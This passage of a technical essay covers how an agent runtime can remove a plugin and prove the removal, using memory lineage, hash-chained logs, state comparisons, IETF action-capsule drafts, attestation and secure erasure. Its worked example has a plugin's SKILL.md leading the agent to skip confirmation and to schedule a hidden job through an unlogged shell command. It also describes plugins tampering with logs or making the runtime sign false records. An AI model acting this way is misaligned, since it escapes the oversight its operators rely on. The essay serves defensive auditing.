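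Even so, labelling leftover material seems sound. Deleting the registry entry for `post_total` doesn't stop an agent from writing the tool again, but a check at registration could. Until there is better evidence on false alarms, the runtime could prompt the user then, since few people register new tools often enough to find the prompts tiresome.

### A summary written while the plugin was loaded

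The hardest residue to judge is text that the model wrote itself. Suppose the agent saves a note to its long-term memory at the end of March, saying that the March total was 4,210.50, that two suppliers sent their invoices late, and that the agent can post totals without asking first. In April the customer removes the invoice-totals plugin.

The note is both residue and legitimate work, and its three statements should be treated differently. The total is a result the customer needs. The remark about late invoices comes from the customer's own documents, which the plugin only helped the agent read. The permission to post without asking comes from the plugin's SKILL.md, and it could lead the agent to skip confirmation with the next accounting tool the customer installs.

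How much needs correcting also depends on why the plugin was removed. If the customer is only changing software, deleting the last statement is enough. If `sum.py` was faulty, the total needs recalculating. If the plugin was malicious, its instructions could have shaped any sentence, so the whole note is suspect.

Leaving the note alone has measurable risks. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) gave agents a secret, let the memory system summarise it and then deleted the original record. With one small model, a single question recovered the secret in about two thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never received the secret never produced it. The summaries copied their sources word for word, so this test provides little evidence about looser summaries. But in a separate test, where a secret survived only as parts in different records, three models reconstructed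 it in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

Asking the agent to forget is unreliable. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that with most memory systems the request changed nothing in the store, and one simple system saved the request as a new memory. Another system, LangMem, deleted facts that nobody had asked it to forget, including the user's street address. The runtime has to find and change the derived notes directly. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) compared three ways to do this: rewriting the summary from cleaned input, deleting it, or replacing it with a marker. All three eliminated the leak in its tests.

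### What deleting the summary would cost

To find every affected note, the runtime needs to know what each one was based on. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, use a strict rule: a note descends from everything the model had in its context when it wrote the note. Nothing that a deleted source could have influenced escapes this rule, but it also condemns notes that have nothing to do with that source. If a note descends from *f* messages and the user deletes a random share *p* of all messages, the note survives with a probability of about

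(1 − *p*)^*f*

If 1 per cent of messages are deleted, a note based on four messages has a 96 per cent chance of surviving, and one based on 150 has a 22 per cent chance. In tests on long conversations, deleting 1 per cent of the messages erased 73.0 per cent of the notes when the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries, but 3.8 per cent when it took notes on four messages at a time.

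The strict rule would be even harsher for plugins, because the system prompt includes every installed skill's description. If the agent writes its notes with that prompt in context, every note since the installation descends from the plugin, including notes about unrelated work. A more practical rule would count only the sessions in which the agent opened SKILL.md or called one of the plugin's tools. This would miss an instruction hidden in the description, so the strict rule still makes sense for a plugin that turns out to be malicious.

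Much of the loss is recoverable. Ameur and colleagues had the model rewrite the erased summaries from the remaining messages. The accuracy of its answers had fallen from 27.8 to 13.8 out of 100 after the deletion, and rewriting the summaries brought it back to 27.9. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) adds that rewritten memories can depend on one another, so a system may have to replace some before others. Rewriting also requires the original material. If the runtime deletes transcripts after 30 days, older summaries can't be rebuilt from them, only kept, edited or deleted.

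Deleted notes can also survive in storage. Ameur and colleagues found that mem0, an open-source memory system, writes the old text of a deleted memory into its history table. In their largest test, an attacker with all the files and current keys recovered 70 of 71 secrets after an ordinary deletion. When each memory was encrypted under its own key, the attacker still recovered 67, because the model had copied the secrets into other notes. Their system, Linera, derives each note's key from the keys of its sources, so destroying one source's key makes every note derived from that source unreadable. The attacker recovered no secrets from it. Linera's method is worth the effort for personal secrets, but most plugin removals only need to stop the agent from acting on a note, and removing the note from the memory that the agent searches is enough for that.

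What a plugin leaves behind is hard to remove mostly because different things are mixed in one long summary. If the agent had saved the March total, the late invoices and the posting rule as three short notes, each with its source, the runtime could delete the posting rule and keep the other two. The total would still be labelled as coming from `sum.py`, in case someone later finds a fault in the script.

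## What would count as evidence that a plugin was unloaded

A runtime can confirm that a plugin's files are the reviewed ones by comparing their digest with the recorded one. Unloading is harder to demonstrate because it requires showing that nothing of the plugin remains. For the invoice-totals plugin, someone would have to check everywhere it could have left something, including the agent's notes, the operating system's scheduler and other companies' servers. No single digest covers all of these places, and much of their content changes for reasons unrelated to the plugin.

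Most deletion software doesn't try to show that the data is gone. *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability* (Hao, Clarke and Zorzo, 2014) pointed out that existing programs returned only success or failure, which the user had to take on trust. A runtime's message that it has uninstalled a plugin has the same weakness. An unload record gives more detail, so someone else can look for gaps.

### The argument behind an unload record

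Since nobody can search everywhere, the record has to narrow down the places where something could remain. It relies on five premises:

1. Every effect of the plugin passed through an interface that the runtime observed.
2. The log of those effects is complete, and nobody has altered it.
3. The runtime reversed each effect or listed it as permanent.
4. Nothing derived from the plugin is still active.
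5. The program that wrote the record was not under the plugin's control.

If all five are true, the plugin has stopped acting and every permanent change it made is listed. If the plugin could have acted through some other route, the record supports a much weaker claim, perhaps only that the plugin is no longer in the runtime's registry.

No single kind of evidence supports all five premises.

| Evidence | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
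|---|---|---|
| The runtime's own message | The removal routine reached its end | Whether the routine covered everything, and whether the plugin had altered the runtime |
| A refused test call | One route to the tool is closed | Other routes, such as a second tool that calls it internally |
| A comparison of the state before and after | The compared places are as expected | Places that nobody compared |
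| A hash-chained log | Nobody has rewritten the entries up to the last hash stored elsewhere | Effects that nobody logged |
| An outside observer | Which processes, connections and files are visible now | Leftovers that are dormant or look ordinary |
| Remote attestation | Which programs the machine loaded as it started | What those programs did afterwards |
| A restart from a pinned image | The old processes are gone and the program files are the reviewed ones | Data stored outside the image |

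### Effects that bypass the runtime

On an ordinary laptop, some effects usually don't pass through an observed interface, because native code and shell commands can bypass the runtime.

The best reply is to confine the plugin in advance to a sandbox that it can reach beyond only through the observed interfaces. Engineers can test the sandbox once, before anyone installs the plugin, and rely on the same tests for other plugins. For a skill, the sandbox has to contain the agent's shell too. The runtime could give the shell a temporary copy of the file system and record what each command changed.

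Reads are harder to account for than writes, because a plugin that reads an invoice changes nothing, and the read can't be undone. The record should therefore list every folder and secret the plugin could read, even if the log doesn't show that it did.

### Missing and altered log entries

If a plugin could delete the log entry for a file it had written, the runtime would have no reason to look for that file. A hash-chained log makes such tampering detectable, because each entry's hash also covers the hash before it:

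*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁ ‖ *entry*ᵢ)

If someone changes entry 40 in a hash-chained log of 100 entries, every hash from the 40th to the 100th changes. But someone with full control of the log can recalculate those hashes, or cut off the last ten entries and leave a shorter, valid chain. The runtime should therefore regularly send the latest hash to a place it cannot rewrite. If it does this every hour on the hour, a plugin that takes over at 10.30 cannot secretly change anything logged before 10.00.

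A chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. A crash can leave such a gap if the runtime posts a total and stops before recording it. *Agent libOS* (2026) presents a research runtime that handles this by recording the intent to carry out an effect separately from its settlement. After a crash, an intent with no settlement marks an effect that needs investigation. A deliberate omission is harder to find and requires comparing the log with the machine's state.

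### Metere's two-way criterion

Metere proposes a precise form of this comparison. The runtime takes one snapshot of a fixed set of files or other objects before a run and another afterwards. *D* is the set of changes between the snapshots. *S* is the set of log entries for irreversible actions that the runtime approved and recorded as successful. The check reduces both to pairs of an operation and a target, such as "delete, report.csv". If π stands for that reduction, the run passes when

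π(*D*) = π(*S*)

with repeated pairs counted separately. Every change needs a matching entry, and every entry needs a matching change. Here is how the check would treat four faults involving invoice-totals.

| Fault | Change found | Log entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent schedules a job by a route that nobody logs | New job | None | Fail |
| The runtime logs the deletion of a token file, but the file is still there | None | Delete the token file | Fail |
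| The runtime approves a change to report.csv, but the change lands in AGENTS.md | AGENTS.md | report.csv | Fail |
| The runtime approves a change to report.csv, and the plugin writes the wrong total in it | report.csv | report.csv | Pass |

The wrong total passes because the check ignores what the plugin wrote. Metere lists three other gaps. An agent can read data and send it out through a channel that neither the snapshots nor the log covers. If someone else changes a file just after the first snapshot, the check treats that change as the agent's. And if an attacker changes a file that the agent also had approval to change, the log entry can appear to account for both changes.

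Metere designed the criterion to test whether the runtime's gate worked, and it suits that purpose, but it needs two changes before it can test an unloading. After a perfect removal, most of the plugin's effects are gone but their log entries remain, so the log no longer matches the changes to the system. The runtime should first cancel each logged effect against its completed inverse, then compare the remaining entries with the difference between snapshots taken before installation and after removal. It should also count reversible actions. Metere's definition of *S* leaves them out, so a buffered write that reached the disk would look like a change without an entry.

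### Attempted, observed and reversed effects

An inverse can finish without an error and still undo nothing, so the record should distinguish running an inverse from observing its result. *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), makes a similar distinction for agents' actions in general. It defines a record called a capsule, which covers one action and gives its effect one of five states.

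| State | Meaning for a call to `post_total` | Evidence in the capsule |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | The agent intends to post the total but has not sent it | At most a digest of the request |
| Dispatched | The runtime has sent the total but seen no reply | Normally a digest of the request |
| Confirmed | The runtime has seen the accounting service's reply | A digest of the reply, which is mandatory |
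| Failed | The runtime has reported a failure | A digest of the failure reply, if there was one |
| Reverted | Somebody has undone the posting | A reference to the original action |

The capsule also records the source of the evidence for the effect. Direct observation by a gate gets the highest grade, and a report from the program that carried out the action gets a lower one. Refused actions get capsules too, because a log of only successful actions could not show that a gate had stopped anything.

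Mih acknowledges that "confirmed" means only that the runtime received certain bytes. If an attacker forges the accounting service's reply, an honest runtime will produce a confirmed capsule for a total that never arrived. *SCITT AI-Agent Action Receipts* (2026), another individual's IETF draft, requires separate results for whether a named person authorised an action, what another machine reported afterwards and whether the intended effect occurred. When the runtime cancels a posted total, for example, the service's reply is only a report, and the customer still has to check the accounts to see whether the total is gone.

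Mih's draft classes a "reverted" effect as dispatched but unconfirmed, so that state is weaker evidence than its name suggests. A runtime that cancels a total should therefore record the cancellation in its own capsule, with a digest of the service's reply. If nobody can confirm that an effect is gone, the safe default is to list it as permanent.

The draft is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted. The latest revision is dated 24 November 2026 and expires on 28 May 2027. Mih's company, Action State Group, has published early implementations in four programming languages. All four can check capsules, but only the Python version can create them. Mih filed intellectual property disclosures about the draft in July 2026, which are worth reading for anyone planning to build on it.

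### Notes and copies that are still active

Even with a perfect log, an agent may continue to follow something it learned from the plugin. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) compared nine methods of removing content from a running agent across three model families. Every method of the kind that deployed systems use failed at least one audit. Selective replay, which the paper proposes, did as well as a complete reset with a fraction of the work. The agent's state from before the content arrived cannot depend on that content, so the runtime returns to a saved copy of that state. It then repeats the later steps without the content, but does not repeat outside actions such as payments.

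Replay would suit a plugin that the user removes an hour after installing it, but after six weeks of daily use, the runtime would have to repeat six weeks of work. The evidence for other methods is incomplete. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, found that early studies of agents test particular components and do not establish removal from all of them together. One method reduced a model's learned use of a tool, but nobody tested what happened to the tool's earlier outputs.

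The best reply to this objection is to narrow the claim by defining "active" material as material that the agent or the operating system could use without anyone first retrieving it from an archive. The runtime can then search the current context, the standing instructions, the scheduled jobs and the agent's searchable memory, and list any archives it did not search. The receipts in OBLIVION, the defence by Shan and colleagues, could support such a claim for the places they cover.

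### A reporter outside the plugin's control

Metere assumes that nobody has compromised the runtime or the storage for its log, which is a large assumption when the plugin is native code that can change the runtime's memory and logs. A signature would not help if the plugin could make the runtime sign a false record. Rampalli (2026) makes this point with the heading "Tamper-Evidence Is Not Honesty" in *Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules*, a companion to Mih's draft.

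The runtime's owner can give the job of reporting to a program under a separate user account, or to another machine, but an outside observer has less evidence to work with. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a scanner for unapproved AI agents on company computers. It examines running processes, network connections, installation records, configuration folders and traces of past use. Home-made agents had no installation record or history, so the scanner had to rely on their activity during the scan and sometimes on their configuration. A leftover script that runs once a month could be even harder to spot, because on most days it has no process or connection. The observer should therefore also list scheduled jobs.

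A sceptic can also ask who checks the observer. Adding another program only moves the problem, so high-security systems often end the chain in hardware. Perito and Tsudik, in *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), outline how remote attestation works on a computer with a Trusted Platform Module, a secure chip:

1. When the computer starts, code that nobody can change hashes the start-up firmware and stores the digest in the chip.
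2. The firmware does the same for the next program before starting it, and the process continues up to the core of the operating system.
3. A remote verifier compares the digests with the expected ones.

Researchers have extended the chain to applications and configuration files. Matching digests show only what the machine loaded, not whether a native plugin later altered it in memory. Under Mih's draft, hardware evidence covers only what the hardware measured, not statements by the measured program. So even if the chip attests to the runtime's program file, the runtime's statement that invoice-totals has been unloaded is not hardware evidence.

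In a sensible removal, the user first removes the plugin and restarts the runtime from a pinned image. The hardware then attests to the new copy before that copy carries out the checks. If the saved settings do not load the old plugin again, none of its code has run inside the new process. The agent's memory and saved conversations usually survive the restart, so they need separate checks.

### Proofs of secure erasure

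With a very small device, a verifier can avoid searching for leftovers by making the device overwrite all its writable memory and prove it. Perito and Tsudik call this a proof of secure erasure:

1. The verifier sends enough random bits to fill the device's writable memory.
2. The device takes the last bits, at least 128 of them, as a key. It uses the key to compute a message authentication code, a kind of keyed hash, over all the other bits.
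3. The verifier does the same calculation and compares the results.

Random data cannot be compressed, so malware that occupies 1,000 bits of memory has to discard at least 1,000 bits that the calculation needs. It also cannot do the calculation as the bits arrive, because the key arrives after the data. If the device returned an ordinary hash instead, malware could process each bit on arrival without storing it.

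The method needs a known, fixed amount of memory and a small program stored in memory that software cannot rewrite. It also assumes that the hardware is unmodified and the device gets no outside help during the test. A simple sensor can meet these conditions. Sending the random data to a sensor with 644 kilobytes of memory took about 59 seconds. Filling a laptop's 500 gigabytes of storage at 100 megabytes a second would take over 80 minutes and erase every file. Most laptops also have a network connection, through which an accomplice could supply the answer.

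To save time, Perito and Tsudik suggest checking a random tenth of the memory, or 512 of 5,120 blocks. They put the chance of detecting malware that occupies 51 blocks at 99.94 per cent, but their formula gives about 99.4 per cent. Small leftovers matter more for unloading. A scheduled job could fit in a single 128-byte block, and this sampling would miss it about nine times in ten.

Fifteen years later, the method was still confined to laboratory tests. In *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025) ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers and erased only 2 to 8 kilobytes at a time. With the fastest hash function for each protocol and device, erasing the largest amount the device allowed took 1.3 to 31 seconds. The fastest protocol guarantees erasure of only 1/32 of the memory.

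*Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) drops the assumption that the device has no outside help. The verifier times the device's replies, so a distant accomplice would answer too late. According to Gil-Pons and colleagues, 71 timed exchanges are enough to guarantee that the device has erased 90 per cent of its memory, with a 0.1 per cent chance that a cheating device passes. The remaining 10 per cent could still hold a small program.

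Special hardware can help prove erasure even if malware controls all the device's software. One such design, described in an abstract on CPS-VO, an online archive of research on computer-controlled physical systems, adds about 0.4 per cent to the device's hardware. The design proves an update, a reset and an erasure in hundreds of milliseconds. These methods would suit plugin code on a door lock or sensor that an agent operates, but they don't affect data already sent elsewhere.

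### A state comparison that finds a leftover job

Suppose a customer installs invoice-totals on 2 March and removes it on 14 April. The runtime has a snapshot from just before the installation. Between those dates, the customer also installs exchange-rates, which adds a tool and a process, and uses the runtime to schedule a nightly backup. For each kind of item, the expected count is the snapshot count, plus the additions in the log, minus the removals.

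| Item | In the snapshot | Logged additions | Logged removals | Expected | Found | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 14 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Hooks | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Plugin processes | 4 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Scheduled jobs | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 7 | 1 |

The customer lists the jobs by name and finds that the extra one runs a copy of `sum.py` on the first of every month. The plugin's SKILL.md had told the agent to schedule it, and the agent had used a shell command whose effects the runtime did not log. Without the log, the rise from five jobs to seven would have looked like two leftovers, and the customer might have deleted the backup as well. Comparing counts alone would not detect a plugin that replaced one job with another, so a real comparison should use a digest of each item.

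Deleting the job is not enough to show that the plugin was unloaded. The job's existence means that the plugin could make changes the runtime didn't observe, so it may have left other things in places the comparison did not cover.

### A sample unload record

The record for this removal might contain the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Plugin | invoice-totals 1.4.0, digest e81b3d57, in use from 2 March to 14 April |
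| Grants | Read the invoices folder, run `sum.py`, call `post_total`, contact accounts.example, use one access token |
| Logged effects | Raised the timeout, opened a connection, added a hook, registered a tool, posted two totals |
| Inverses run | Deleted the tool, removed the hook, closed the connection, restored the timeout to 30 seconds |
| Permanent effects | The totals for February and March, which the customer is keeping |
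| Leftovers found | One scheduled job with no log entry, which the customer deleted |
| Checks made | A second comparison found nothing unexplained. A test call to `post_total` failed. The operating system lists no process from the plugin's container. The accounting service rejects the old token. |
| Items not checked | Backups, saved transcripts, paraphrased notes, other effects of shell commands, data held by the invoice firm |
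| Reporter | A monitor under a separate user account, after a restart. Another machine holds the latest log hash. |
| Conclusion | The plugin is out of the registry and its code is out of memory. The runtime reversed its known effects, except for the two totals. The record makes no claim about derived information. |

The row listing items not checked deserves as much care as the checks, because an investigator would start there if the invoice firm later turned out to have been malicious.

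The record can itself be a privacy risk. Mih warns that nobody can retract a record once its digest is in a public log, and that hashing a short or predictable value does not hide it. For example, an amount below 10,000 has only a million possible values to the nearest cent, so anyone could hash them all and find the March total. The customer should add a long random value to the record, store only the digest of the whole record in a public log, and keep the record private.

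### Records in deployed systems

As of early December 2026, searches of the web and research preprints had found no deployed runtime that issues unload records. The searches did not cover vendors' documentation, so such a feature may exist.

The nearest practice found is signed receipts for tool calls. *Signed Audit Trails for Claude Code Tool Calls*, from skills.sh, explains how to produce one for every shell command, file edit and web request in Claude Code. Each receipt is part of a hash chain, and anyone with the public key can check it offline. The receipts could form much of the log behind an unload record, although a receipt for a shell command probably would not show everything the command changed. A plugin called protect-mcp produces the receipts, so anyone who can remove plugins may also be able to stop the recording.

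*Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), another individual's draft submitted to the IETF, proposes similar receipts for the Model Context Protocol, which has no auditing mechanism. It would typically put the recorder in a proxy between the agent and the tool server, which is better because the recorder then runs outside the tool server's process. The receipts leave out the contents of requests to protect privacy. They could show that the agent called `post_total` twice, but the customer would need another record to find out which totals it posted.
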